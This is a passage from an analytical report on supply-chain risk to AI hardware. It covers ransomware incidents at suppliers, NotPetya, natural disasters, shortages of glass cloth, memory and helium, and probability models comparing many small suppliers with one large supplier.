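| Unimicron, 2025 | Over 10,000 | Not disclosed | Subsidiary's systems; 377 GB claimed | None reported | Not disclosed |
| Data I/O, 2025 | 100 | Not disclosed | Production and shipping | None reported | Probably material |
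| Advantest, 2026 | Over 7,000 | Not disclosed | Part of its network | None reported | Not disclosed |
| Foxconn, May 2026 | Hundreds of thousands | Not disclosed | Some factory work; 8 TB claimed | Schematics reportedly exposed | Not disclosed |
| Foxconn, December 2026 | Hundreds of thousands | Not disclosed | 55 GB claimed | None reported | Not material, according to Foxconn |

Only Data I/O is clearly below the EU's 250-person limit, though Kinmax may be too. The costs are not directly comparable because TSMC recorded an accounting loss, MKS estimated missing revenue, and the Toyota figure is an outsider's rough calculation.

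It is unclear how the attackers got in for most of these cases, so it is hard to judge whether better defences would have prevented them. Where companies have explained it, the weak points were ordinary: an unchecked machine, a remote-access device and a test system. Any of these could exist at a firm of any size.

### Size, dependence and replaceability

In the table, attacks on smaller suppliers did not tend to cause more damage, so small size does not appear to be the cause. The attack on Data I/O stopped the company's own production, with no reported stoppages at its customers. MKS has about 100 times as many staff, and the attack on it apparently cost one customer $250 million in expected sales.

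As with ASPEED's management chips, the number of customers who depend on a supplier is a better guide to how far the damage can spread. MKS sells to many of the companies that build chip-making machines, and TSMC manufactures chips for hundreds of firms. But the loss can be large even if only one customer depends on the supplier. Kojima's failure cost Toyota roughly $37 million in a day, while Applied Materials expected to lose $250 million over a quarter, or about $2.8 million a day.

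How easily the customer could replace the supplier explains that difference better. Toyota Times' *Deepening Ties in Difficult Times* (2023) points out that a car can't be assembled if a single component is missing. Toyota had no other source that could deliver Kojima's parts by Tuesday morning and too little stock to wait, while TSMC could do without Kinmax immediately.

The damage from an outage depends on how long the supplier is down and how long its customers can manage without it, so a short outage does little harm even when the supplier is irreplaceable. Chip designers could not have moved their orders from TSMC to another factory even within months, but TSMC was running again in three days and caught up on most of the work.

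The weakness in this comparison is that it is easy to call a supplier irreplaceable after its customer has stopped work. A fair test would rate every supplier's replaceability before any attacks, then record which attacks hurt customers. Nobody has published such a test for AI hardware, and a handful of stoppages is too few to separate the effects of size, dependence and replaceability statistically.

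None of the three explains the thefts very well. Replacing a supplier doesn't recover a schematic that has already been published. The MSI theft mattered because the company held signing keys, and the consequences would have been much the same if a 60-person firmware firm had held them. To judge its exposure to theft, a buyer needs to know which of its files and keys a supplier has and whether that supplier still needs them.

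### Which attacks become public

These cases are not a random sample of attacks on hardware suppliers. As in the databases, incidents at large companies are more likely to become public. Ransomware gangs also choose which victims to name, and they often leave out those who pay. They prefer famous names, which is why the attack on Kinmax became known as a threat to TSMC.

Foxconn's record shows how fame can affect the evidence. Cult of Mac also lists ransomware attacks on the company in 2020, 2022 and 2024, bringing its total to at least five publicly known incidents in seven years. The count may reflect weak security, the number of factories and subsidiaries Foxconn has, or journalists reporting anything that happens to Apple's main assembler.

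Tampering appears as rarely in these cases as in the incident databases. Few cases would come to light however often it happened, because extortionists have to reveal an attack to get paid, while spies who have altered a component want to keep it secret.

In the table, the infected tool at TSMC comes closest to a product altered before delivery, but the malware seems to have got there by accident. A deliberate case involved ASUS, a Taiwanese maker of computers and servers. In 2018, attackers added malicious code to its program for updating computers, and ASUS's own servers distributed the altered version with a genuine signature. The security company Kaspersky, which disclosed the attack in March 2019, found the altered program on 57,000 of its customers' machines. The code contained a list of about 600 computers that the attackers apparently wanted to reach. The attack altered update software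 for personal computers, not hardware or an AI server, but it went through a large, established manufacturer whose signature customers had good reason to trust.

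## How the loss of one supplier stops production elsewhere

A factory can finish only as many machines as its scarcest part allows. Suppose an assembler has enough of everything for 1,000 AI servers except coolant pumps, and enough pumps for only 600. It can finish 600 servers, and the rest have to wait. If each server needs aᵢ units of part i, and the assembler has xᵢ of them, then

output = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ).

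This formula doesn't include prices, so a missing cheap part, like Kojima's cup holders at Toyota, can hold up production as much as a missing expensive one.

As the attacks on Kojima and Kinmax showed, whether the loss of a supplier stops production depends largely on how easily the buyer can replace it. Another distributor may deliver a standard screw the next day, but a new source of the glass cloth inside AI chip packages takes years, because the maker has to develop the glass, learn to draw and weave it, and pass its customers' tests. DIGITIMES counts new glass cloth capacity as real supply only once the maker has raised the share of its output that is usable and customers have approved the product.

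As a rough rule, losing a supplier stops the buyer's production for the time it takes the supplier to recover or the buyer to replace it, whichever is shorter, minus the time the buyer's stock lasts. If the supplier needs 60 days to recover, a replacement would take 180, and the buyer has 20 days of stock, production stops for about 40 days.

### Why the price of a part matters less than its supply

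Shortages usually raise prices, but for many inputs to AI hardware the higher price does little harm. Akimitsu explains this with the input's share of the product's cost:

θ = p × x / C,

where p is the input's price, x is the quantity in each product, and C is the product's total cost. A 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the cost of the product by θ percent. Suppose a chip that costs $5,000 to make contains $5 of some material, so θ is 0.1 percent. If the material becomes ten times as expensive, the chip costs $45 more, an increase of 0.9 percent. If the material runs out, there is no chip at any price. Akimitsu concludes that the danger with such inputs is losing them, and gives gallium as the clearest example.

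Glass cloth is another example. Nittobo's *有価証券報告書* (2026), the Japanese weaver's annual filing, puts sales of its electronic materials at ¥49.3 billion in the year to March 2026. That is about $310 million, enough to buy about 1,100 AI servers at the $280,000 each that Greg Lui's company allegedly paid. The sales figure also includes glass for many other products. Memory is different because it makes up a large part of a server's cost, so buyers face both short supply and a noticeably higher bill.

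Buyers often don't pay suppliers to keep spare capacity, though they should be willing to, because going without a part costs much more than the part itself. A supplier that builds an extra production line bears the whole cost, while its customers get most of the benefit. In Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*, Yole Group analyst Bilal Hachemi says that makers of chip substrates have always worked on thin margins, so even a modest rise in demand can cause a shortage.

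### The arithmetic of sole sources

A sole source is the only supplier from which a buyer can get a part in practice. Suppose a server contains 50 sole-source inputs, and each has a 1 percent chance of stopping in any year. The chance that all 50 keep going is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. The chance that at least one stops is therefore

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent.

A supplier with a 1 percent chance of stopping in any year looks very reliable on its own, averaging one stoppage a century, but a buyer who depends on many such suppliers should expect at least one to stop in roughly two years out of five. The 1 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has published stoppage rates for the suppliers of AI servers.

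Now suppose the buyer finds a second source for every input, meaning another approved supplier that can deliver an equivalent part. If the two fail independently and either can carry the full volume, the chance that both stop in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. For 50 inputs, the chance of losing at least one is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 percent.

Even this is a little pessimistic, because two stoppages in the same year may not overlap. If each lasts a month, they overlap about one time in six.

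The improvement is large, but both conditions are hard to meet. Second sources often run near full capacity, especially in a shortage. If each of the two suppliers can deliver only half of what the buyer needs, a stoppage at either one cuts production, and there are now 100 suppliers that might stop.

The other condition is that suppliers fail independently. A common-cause failure is one event that affects several suppliers because they share a location, part, program or subcontractor. Reliability engineers often model this by assuming that a fixed fraction of failures is shared. If each supplier has a 1 percent chance of stopping and one stoppage in ten affects both, a pair has a 0.1 percent chance of a shared stoppage, ten times the chance of two unrelated ones.

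| Supply of the 50 inputs | Yearly chance that at least one runs short |
|---|---|
| One supplier each | 39% |
| Two independent suppliers, each able to deliver everything | 0.5% |
| The same, but one stoppage in ten hits both | 5.3% |
| Two independent suppliers, each able to deliver only half | 63%, but only half the supply is lost |

A small amount of sharing therefore removes most of the benefit shown by the simple calculation, although 5.3 percent is still far better than 39 percent.

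### Suppliers in the same place

Two suppliers in the same place can fail together, as happened in Spruce Pine, North Carolina. The town's mines produce an estimated 70 to 90 percent of the world's purest natural quartz. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles lined with this quartz, because impurities from an ordinary crucible would ruin the crystal. Two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, mine it, so each is nominally a second source for the other. When Hurricane Helene struck in September 2024, both stopped on the same day, and both depended on the same damaged roads, railway and power lines.

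Sibelco resumed production about two weeks later, and The Quartz Corp also restarted that autumn. Crucible makers had stocks, and no large chip maker reported having to cut production. Buyers avoided harm because the interruption was short, and having two suppliers did little to help.

Taiwan has a similar problem on a much larger scale, because TSMC shares the island with many makers of boards, glass cloth and servers. On 3 April 2024, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake shook TSMC's factories. The company had more than 70 percent of its tools running again within ten hours, and estimated its losses at about NT$3 billion after insurance. A weaker earthquake in January 2025, closer to its southern factories, cost it about NT$5.3 billion.

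TSMC had to scrap wafers both times, but it didn't disclose how many were for AI chips. The loss in 2025 equalled about 0.6 percent of that quarter's revenue of NT$839 billion. These earthquakes show that TSMC can recover quickly from moderate damage. They are much weaker evidence of how it would recover from an earthquake that wrecked buildings or cut off power for weeks, when most of the alternative suppliers in Taiwan could be down as well.

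### What NotPetya cost the victims' customers

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware but made victims' data unrecoverable. The attackers delivered it through the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Press accounts describe the program's maker as a small family business. Businesses in Ukraine used M.E.Doc to file taxes, so multinational companies had it on computers at their Ukrainian subsidiaries. From there, the malware spread through their networks around the world.

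NotPetya forced the shipping company Maersk to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and it left the drug maker Merck unable to fill some vaccine orders. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) measured how the attack affected such companies' customers. From company filings and more than 4,500 news articles, they identified eight listed companies that NotPetya had hit directly, with reported costs of $1.8 billion. They then used a database of business relationships to find 233 customers of those eight.

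The economists used accounts from 2014 to 2018 to compare each customer, before and after the attack, with companies of similar size in the same country and industry that did not buy from the victims. Relative to those companies, the customers' operating profit fell by 1.3 percent of their assets, a drop equal to a quarter of the typical company's profit. The customers' combined loss comes to about $7.3 billion, four times the losses of the companies hit directly.

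The fourfold figure is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying an average effect by the customers' assets. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true fall could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.5 percent of assets. The evidence that a loss occurred is stronger than the evidence for its exact size, because the loss appeared in all five versions of the comparison and the two groups had followed similar trends before the attack.

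Customers with one to four suppliers in the victim's industry lost 2.9 percent of assets, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. This is the best evidence that alternative suppliers help during a cyberattack, but the industries in the data are broad, so five suppliers in one industry may not all sell the same thing. Losses were also larger when the victim spent heavily on research relative to its sales, which Crosignani and colleagues take as a sign that its products were hard to replace.

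Customers used their cash and borrowed more from banks to get through the crisis, and did not noticeably cut jobs or investment. Within six months they had formed 13 to 15 percent more new relationships with suppliers in the victim's industry than comparable companies had. Later, they were more likely to drop the victim. In the version published in 2023, Crosignani and colleagues add that the new suppliers had stronger cybersecurity.

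The customers in the NotPetya study were buying from Maersk, Merck and FedEx, so they would have suffered the same losses even if they had refused every small supplier. NotPetya is still one of the best examples for the argument against small suppliers, because an attacker used one small firm to reach some of the world's largest companies. That firm's software, M.E.Doc, was dangerous to the multinationals because so many companies in Ukraine ran it and because the multinationals' own networks let the malware spread from a local tax computer to the rest of the business.

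### Natural disasters and specific inputs

Natural disasters provide a cleaner test than cyberattacks, because whether a hurricane hits a company doesn't depend on how well the company is managed. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) examined major American disasters over 30 years in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*. They treated a supplier as hit if the disaster struck the county where it was headquartered, then tracked its customers' sales.

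A customer's sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points after a disaster hit one of its suppliers. For every dollar of sales that suppliers lost, customers lost $2.40. Customers' sales did not later rise above normal, so the customers never recovered what they had lost.

These losses occurred only when the supplier made specific inputs, which are hard to get elsewhere. Barrot and Sauvagnat measured specificity by whether the goods trade on open exchanges or at standard prices, by the supplier's research spending, and by its patents, and all three measures gave the same result. The customer's other suppliers lost sales too, because a factory that is missing one part stops ordering the rest. A small maker of server brackets can therefore lose sales when a large memory company fails.

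The data leave out most small private suppliers because they came from American listed companies, which must name any customer that accounts for more than a tenth of their sales. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) covered many more such suppliers when they traced the effects of Japan's March 2011 earthquake and tsunami. They used records on about half of all Japanese firms, including nearly all with more than five employees.

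| Relationship to the firms in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Their customers | 3.8 |
| Their suppliers | 3.1 |
| Their customers' customers | 2.8 |
| Their suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 |

Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the 2011 earthquake and tsunami cut Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points over the following year, although the four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 percent of the country's output. In their model, the disaster would have cut growth by 0.21 points if firms in those prefectures had not traded with firms elsewhere.

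The Japanese study found harm two steps away from the disaster, whereas the NotPetya study found none among the customers' customers. The earthquake hit a whole region at once and damaged buildings, roads and power supplies, while many of NotPetya's victims had resumed work within a month. The Japanese data also include small firms, which may have had less stock and cash to get through the disruption.

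Some suppliers to the AI hardware industry operate in parts of Japan at risk from earthquakes. Fukushima was one of the four prefectures, and Nittobo has woven glass cloth in the city of Fukushima since 1969. The filing lists a major earthquake among the risks to its production. Carvalho and colleagues also modelled a future earthquake in the Tokai region of central Japan. They found that such an earthquake has a more than 10 percent chance of happening over 30 years and could cut growth by up to 2.17 points. The substrate maker Ibiden has its headquarters and important plants in the same part of the country.

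### Glass cloth and memory: shortages without a stoppage

AI chip packages need a grade of glass cloth called T-glass, and Nittobo makes about 90 percent of it, according to TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026). Although nothing has gone wrong at Nittobo's factories, demand has grown faster than it can build furnaces, which have to melt the glass at 1,600 to 1,700°C. Each new generation of AI chips also tends to have a larger package, so it needs more cloth.

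By April 2026, prices had risen by 20 to 30 percent, and the wait for copper-clad laminate, the board material made from such cloth, had grown from 8–10 weeks to more than 20. In June, Wang (2026) reported in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* that the shortage would probably last through the following year. In August, Nittobo aimed to triple its capacity, but its president warned that "even this expansion will not be enough", according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B* (2026). The shortage continued in November, when Li (2026) reported in *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* that Nittobo planned to spend another ¥20 billion and aimed to reach 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 capacity by fiscal 2029.

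There is no sign that the output of AI chips fell. NVIDIA was increasing production of its Vera Rubin racks during the same months, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had secured all its materials. The shortage probably kept output from growing as fast as buyers wanted, but Nittobo's accounts can't show by how much. Its sales of electronic materials rose by 20 percent in the year to March 2026, but higher prices could explain much of the increase.

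The shortage has instead affected who gets the cloth. NVIDIA approached Nittobo directly, although several companies stand between them in the supply chain. Hachemi had never seen a chip company do that with a supplier of substrate materials. TrendForce cites a report that NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's best cloth for the year. A smaller chip designer with less money to commit is more likely to go without the cloth.

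Alternative suppliers are emerging slowly. Asahi Kasei, a large Japanese materials company, entered the market in April 2026, according to DIGITIMES. Taiwan Glass and several Chinese weavers are trying to make cloth comparable to Nittobo's, but Tom's Hardware reported that too little of their output was usable. Nittobo has also hired a rival, Nan Ya Plastics of Taiwan, to weave about a fifth of its cloth by 2027. This adds capacity, but a fault in Nittobo's glass could affect the cloth woven by both companies.

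Memory chips have followed a similar course, though their suppliers are much bigger. In October 2025, SK hynix said it had sold all its chips for 2026. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta asked Micron for as much memory as it could deliver, at any price, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (Hur and Samtani, 2026) describes how the bottleneck moved from chip factories and packaging to memory within two to three years, and reports forecasts that memory prices would rise another 50 percent in a single quarter.

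High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made in the same factories as ordinary memory and takes roughly three times as much silicon per bit, so makers of phones and PCs bore part of the shortage as HBM production grew. As with glass cloth, limited memory supply has slowed the growth of AI chip output but has not made output fall. HBM has three suppliers instead of one, but this has not helped buyers much because all three are producing at full capacity.

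### Export controls and the Gulf

A government can cut off a supplier that is still able to produce. China, which refines about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, began requiring export licences for it in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in December 2024. The price outside China rose sharply. In November 2025, China suspended the ban until 27 November 2026 but kept the licensing system.

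Neither measure is known to have reduced the output of AI chips. The processors are made of silicon, and gallium goes mainly into power converters and the lasers of optical links. World production is only about 909 tonnes a year, so a buyer can store a useful reserve in a small warehouse. In the longer run, aluminium refineries can replace lost supply, because gallium is a by-product of refining. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing ore-processing streams could yield five times current production if refineries installed the equipment to recover it. But Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived, and investors in a new plant have to fear being undercut in the same way.

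Supply to China can also be cut. The Japanese company Ajinomoto makes more than 95 percent of the insulating film that separates the wiring layers in chip substrates. In August 2026, it reportedly told customers in mainland China that it would reduce their supply by 30 percent (James, 2026, *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*). Chinese producers meet less than 5 percent of the country's demand for the film, and their substitutes still have to pass customers' tests. Chinese chip makers could lose output if the cut lasts longer than their stocks, while American buyers can still rely on Ajinomoto.

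Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and find leaks. About a third of the world's supply comes from Qatar, as a by-product of natural gas, and normally leaves by ship through the narrow Strait of Hormuz. Buyers can't keep large reserves in ordinary containers, because liquid helium starts to boil off after several weeks.

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, traffic through the Strait of Hormuz largely stopped. Qatar halted gas production in early March, which also stopped its helium production. SK hynix said at the time that it had enough helium in stock and several suppliers. The fighting also closed airspace around the Gulf's large cargo airports, which lengthened flights between Asia and Europe. Servers flown from Taiwan to the United States cross the Pacific, so American data centres were less exposed to these delays.

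The effects spread beyond helium and freight. In August, TrendForce reported that tension in the region was still keeping energy costs high, and that Nittobo might raise its prices again if this continued. No large chip maker is known to have cut AI chip production because of a helium shortage.

### How large the suppliers were

| Input | Main suppliers and approximate staff | Situation in late 2026 | Effect on AI chip output |
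|---|---|---|---|
| Glass cloth | Nittobo, 2,800 | Still short | Slower growth |
| HBM and other memory | SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, tens of thousands each | Still short | Slower growth |
| Packaging film | Ajinomoto, over 30,000 | Reported cut for Chinese customers | None known |
| Gallium | Chinese refiners, including the aluminium giant Chalco | Licensing system; ban suspended until late November | None known |
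| Pure quartz | Sibelco, thousands; The Quartz Corp, hundreds | Recovered from the 2024 hurricane | None known |
| Chip manufacture in Taiwan | TSMC, over 80,000 | Recovered from the 2024 and 2025 earthquakes | Small, brief losses |
| Helium | QatarEnergy, thousands | Regional tension persisted in August | None known |

None of the named suppliers is clearly below the EU limit of 250 staff, and most are far above it. Nittobo's sales of about $750 million are modest next to its customers', but it has more than ten times as many employees as a small supplier. A buyer who avoided small firms would still depend on every company in the table.

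Small suppliers may still cause many stoppages that, like their cyber incidents, never become public. An assembler may not know that it has no alternative to a 60-person connector maker until that firm misses a delivery. Hur and Samtani cite a global survey in which most companies understood their supply risks only as far as tier 1. A buyer may therefore learn that a small tier 4 firm was its sole source only after deliveries have stopped.

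## What removing small suppliers does to the total risk

A buyer who drops small suppliers usually ends up with fewer suppliers, each providing more of the equipment. The remaining firms may be more secure, but a failure at any of them does more damage. A simple model shows when dropping small suppliers lowers or raises the buyer's total risk. All its probabilities and costs are illustrative.

### Five small suppliers or one large one

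Suppose a data-centre operator buys one part, such as a management controller, from five small suppliers, each providing a fifth of the supply. Each supplier has a 4 percent chance per year of being compromised, meaning that an attacker gains control of everything the supplier delivers that year. Compromises at the five suppliers are independent. The operator could instead buy everything from one large supplier with a 1 percent chance per year of being compromised. The small suppliers are less secure in this example, which favours the advice to avoid them.

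The chance that all five small suppliers escape is 0.96⁵, or 81.5 percent, so the chance that at least one is compromised is 18.5 percent. On average, 4 percent of the equipment is compromised. For half or more to be compromised, at least three of the five suppliers must fail in the same year, which has a probability of

10 × 0.04³ × 0.96² + 5 × 0.04⁴ × 0.96 + 0.04⁵ ≈ 0.06 percent.

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three suppliers out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. With a single large supplier, either all the equipment is compromised or none is, so all three measures are 1 percent.

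| Suppliers | Any equipment compromised | Expected share compromised | Half or more compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small | 18.5% | 4% | 0.06% |
| One large | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One small | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Five large | 4.9% | 1% | 0.001% |

Switching from five small suppliers to one large one makes it 18 times less likely that an attacker gets in anywhere, but about 17 times more likely that the operator loses half its fleet or more. The bottom two rows separate the effect of supplier size from the effect of the number of suppliers. Five large suppliers are better than five small ones on every measure, so the added risk of losing half the fleet or more comes entirely from having one supplier instead of five. Several large suppliers would often be the best choice, but for many parts of an AI server there aren't five to choose from.

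Which measure matters depends on the harm. A spy who wants to copy an AI model may need only one compromised server that holds it. An operator that has to replace suspect parts pays roughly in proportion to the share affected, while one that loses half its servers may have to turn customers away. Secrets are a special case because suppliers hold copies of them. If each of the five small suppliers has the complete drawings of an unreleased server, a theft from any one supplier exposes the whole set of drawings.

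To compare total risk, the operator has to assign a cost to each outcome. Suppose any compromise costs $10 million, and losing half the fleet or more costs a further $500 million. Removing the small suppliers then lowers the average yearly cost of compromises by about $1.7 million but raises the average yearly cost of losing half the fleet or more by about $4.7 million, so the total rises. In this example, removal lowers the total only if the further cost of losing half the fleet or more is less than about 19 times the cost of a single compromise.

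### The general conditions

The same reasoning works for any number of small suppliers. Let *n* be their number, *s* the yearly chance that each one is compromised, and *b* the chance for the large supplier. Removing the small suppliers lowers the risk under these conditions:

| The buyer wants to reduce | Removal helps if | Limit for *b* in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of any compromise | *b* < 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ | 18.5% |
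| The expected share compromised | *b* < *s* | 4% |
| The chance that everything is compromised | *b* < *s*ⁿ | One in ten million |

A large supplier with a 10 percent chance of being compromised would therefore still reduce the chance of any compromise, even though it is much less secure than each small supplier. That limit rises with the number of small suppliers and is 33.5 percent with ten.

In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, a 2005 article on uniform software, Geer calculated the chance that at least one of a company's 5,000 computers is compromised. If one infected machine can infect the rest, a 1-in-7,200 chance per machine gives the attacker better than even odds. A buyer with thousands of suppliers has a similar problem if an attacker needs to compromise only one of them.

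No large supplier could realistically keep its risk of total compromise within the limit of one in ten million. But that figure also greatly understates the risk from the small suppliers, because a single flaw in a component that all five use could compromise them all.

### The least careful supplier

The saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link describes just one way people's efforts can combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983), an economic analysis of shared goods, covers cases where the result depends on the smallest contribution, the sum of all contributions, or the largest one. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer security and illustrates them with a city's defences. An attacker can climb a wall at its lowest point, several builders can strengthen a wall together, and if a city has several walls, only the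 highest may matter.

The three rules correspond roughly to the three conditions in the table. If a single compromise is enough to do the damage, the least secure supplier matters most. The expected share depends on all the suppliers. To compromise everything, an attacker has to defeat even the most secure supplier, so one very careful firm can prevent a total loss. People who use the weakest-link argument for removing small suppliers assume that one compromise is enough.

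Varian also asked how much effort each member would choose to make. In a weakest-link system, reliability depends on the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, because nobody gains by being more careful than that member. If members' costs vary, adding members makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost of effort. Where only total effort matters, adding members makes the system more reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a low cost of effort.

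The member with the lowest ratio isn't necessarily the smallest firm. Security often costs a small supplier more relative to its sales, but the supplier may also have more to lose. A 60-person company that earns half its revenue from one buyer has a strong reason to prevent a breach that could end the contract, while a conglomerate that earns a thousandth of its revenue from the same buyer may barely be affected if its contract ends.

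*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) showed how one careless firm can discourage others from protecting themselves. In its example, two airlines each decide whether to screen the bags they check in. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20 percent chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in one of its own bags. There is also a 10 percent chance that an unscreened bag from the other airline will be transferred to it and explode. Screening costs 185.

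Screening costs each airline 185. If the other airline screens, screening reduces an airline's expected loss by 200, which is more than it costs. If the other doesn't, the reduction is only 180, because a transferred bag could still destroy the plane. Each airline therefore does best by copying the other. If neither screens, each faces an expected loss of 280. Both would be better off if both screened, but neither gains by starting alone.

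The problem is worse in a computer network, because one infected machine can infect all the others, whereas a bomb explodes only once. With the same probabilities and loss, protection under Kunreuther and Heal's formula for networks is worth 180 to a firm with one unprotected neighbour, 131 with four, and about 77 with nine. A supplier that shares a maintenance network with nine unprotected firms would have little reason to spend 185 on its own security.

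This is a good argument for removing some suppliers, since dropping the unprotected ones could give the others a reason to invest. But the firms in the model are identical, so it doesn't account for size. One remedy Kunreuther and Heal suggest is for airlines to refuse bags from any airline that doesn't screen them. A hardware buyer could similarly refuse suppliers that lack specific protections, whatever their size.

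### Changing the assumptions

Each row of the next table changes one assumption of the original model. The figure before the slash is for five small suppliers, and the figure after it is for one large supplier.

| Assumption | Any compromised | Expected share | Half or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.5% / 1% | 4% / 1% | 0.06% / 1% |
| Attackers target the large supplier more often | 18.5% / 20% | 4% / 20% | 0.06% / 20% |
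| The small suppliers share a firmware vendor | 15.1% / 1% | 4% / 1% | 1.03% / 1% |
| Attackers move to the large supplier | 18.5% / 4.9% | 4% / 4.9% | 0.06% / 4.9% |
| The large supplier buys from the same five firms | 18.5% / 19.3% | 4% / 5.0% | 0.06% / 1.06% |

If the large supplier has a 20 percent chance of being compromised each year, five times the chance for each small supplier, removing the small suppliers makes every measure worse. The Cyentia Institute modelled a slightly larger gap for cyber incidents in general. But most of those incidents never affect a company's products, so 20 percent is not an estimate of how often large suppliers deliver compromised equipment.

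In the row for the shared firmware vendor, each small supplier's total chance of compromise is still 4 percent, but 1 percentage point now comes from a compromise of the vendor that hits all five at once. The remaining risk, about 3 percent for each supplier, is still independent. The chance of at least one compromise falls slightly because more of the failures coincide. But the chance of losing half the fleet rises from 0.06 to 1.03 percent, so the five small suppliers lose their main advantage over the large one.

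The large supplier might use the same vendor, just as several big server brands use AMI's management firmware. The supplier's chance of being compromised would then rise to about 2 percent. The operator would again be less likely to lose half its fleet with the five small suppliers, but only by a factor of two.

### The argument over uniform products

Computer security specialists have argued for more than 20 years about the danger of having everyone use the same product. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) makes the best-known case against relying on a single product. At the time, Windows accounted for 94 percent of consumer operating systems sold in the United States, so a worm that worked on one computer would work on nearly all of them.

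Geer and colleagues point out that spare equipment protects an operator from random faults but does little against an attack on a flaw that every machine shares. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which published their report, was not a neutral party, since it had already warned about Microsoft's dominance during the American antitrust case against the company.

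In the 2005 article, Geer cited a simulation in which damage rose sharply once a single product ran on 43 percent of the computers in a network. ASPEED and the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory are well above that share in their markets. The threshold may not apply to their chips, though, because a flaw in a memory chip doesn't spread from one server to the next as a worm does.

Critics answered that variety is expensive and can itself weaken security. Cost is the main reason that companies standardise, according to Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*. According to ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004), skilled security staff are scarce and can protect one standard web server better than eight different ones. These problems also arise with hardware suppliers. For example, if a buyer's security team has 1,000 hours a year to review makers of management controllers,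 it can use all of them on one maker or 200 on each of five.

Schneier, one of the seven specialists, later accepted much of this criticism. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he argued that experts can secure one operating system better than less expert staff can secure two. A network with several products is also open to attack through any of them, which is the weakest-link problem again. And computers with the same software still differ in their settings, updates and firewalls, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. The Storm worm, for instance, infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.

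Schneier also wrote that "two is little better than one", which the model only partly supports. Compared with a single supplier, two large suppliers, each providing half the equipment and each with a 1 percent chance of compromise, double the chance of losing at least half the fleet, to about 2 percent. But they cut the chance of losing everything from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. With three such suppliers, the chance of losing at least half is 0.03 percent, because two must fail in the same year. So a buyer that wants to keep most of its fleet running gains much more from a third independent supplier than from a second.

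In 2007, the US Air Force asked a group of experts whether it should put the same software on all its desktop computers. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), recommended doing so. The experts believed that most attacks exploited badly configured machines, and that a single configuration prepared by specialists would prevent many of those mistakes. But attackers would then start looking for flaws in the shared software itself.

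The proposed answer was to have each computer automatically rearrange its software in memory, so that an attack written for one machine would probably fail on another. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) called uniform software combined with this automatic variety "a very sensible defense". However, a failed attack often crashes the program, so the data stays secret but the machine stops working. The approach is also hard to apply to chips, because a factory prints every copy of a chip from the same masks.

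The argument remains unresolved partly because the two sides worry about different losses. Those who favour one well-guarded product mostly want to keep attackers out, while those who favour variety want something to still work after an attack. The number of machines running a product doesn't settle the argument either. Resilient Cyber's *Systemic Concentrated Cyber Risks* cites an estimate of $5.4 billion in direct losses from the 2024 outage caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, although the outage hit only about 1 percent of Windows devices. Many of those devices were at airlines, hospitals and banks, so a limit on market share alone would not have prevented the damage.

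### Attackers who move to the remaining suppliers

The original model gives each supplier a fixed chance of being attacked, but real attackers choose their targets. In *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013), an attacker picks the part of a network where it can do the most damage. A firm that improves its defences then shifts the attack to another firm. Each firm therefore has an extra reason to spend on security, even though some of that spending only moves the harm elsewhere.

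Suppose the attacker makes one attempt a year on each of the five small suppliers, each with a 4 percent chance of success. If the operator replaces them with a large supplier, the attacker makes all five attempts there, each with a 1 percent chance. The large supplier's yearly chance of compromise becomes 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent.

The switch still reduces the chance of any compromise, from 18.5 to 4.9 percent. But the expected share compromised rises from 4 to 4.9 percent, even though each attempt is a quarter as likely to succeed. The chance of any compromise would exceed its earlier level only if the attacker made at least 21 attempts a year on the large supplier.

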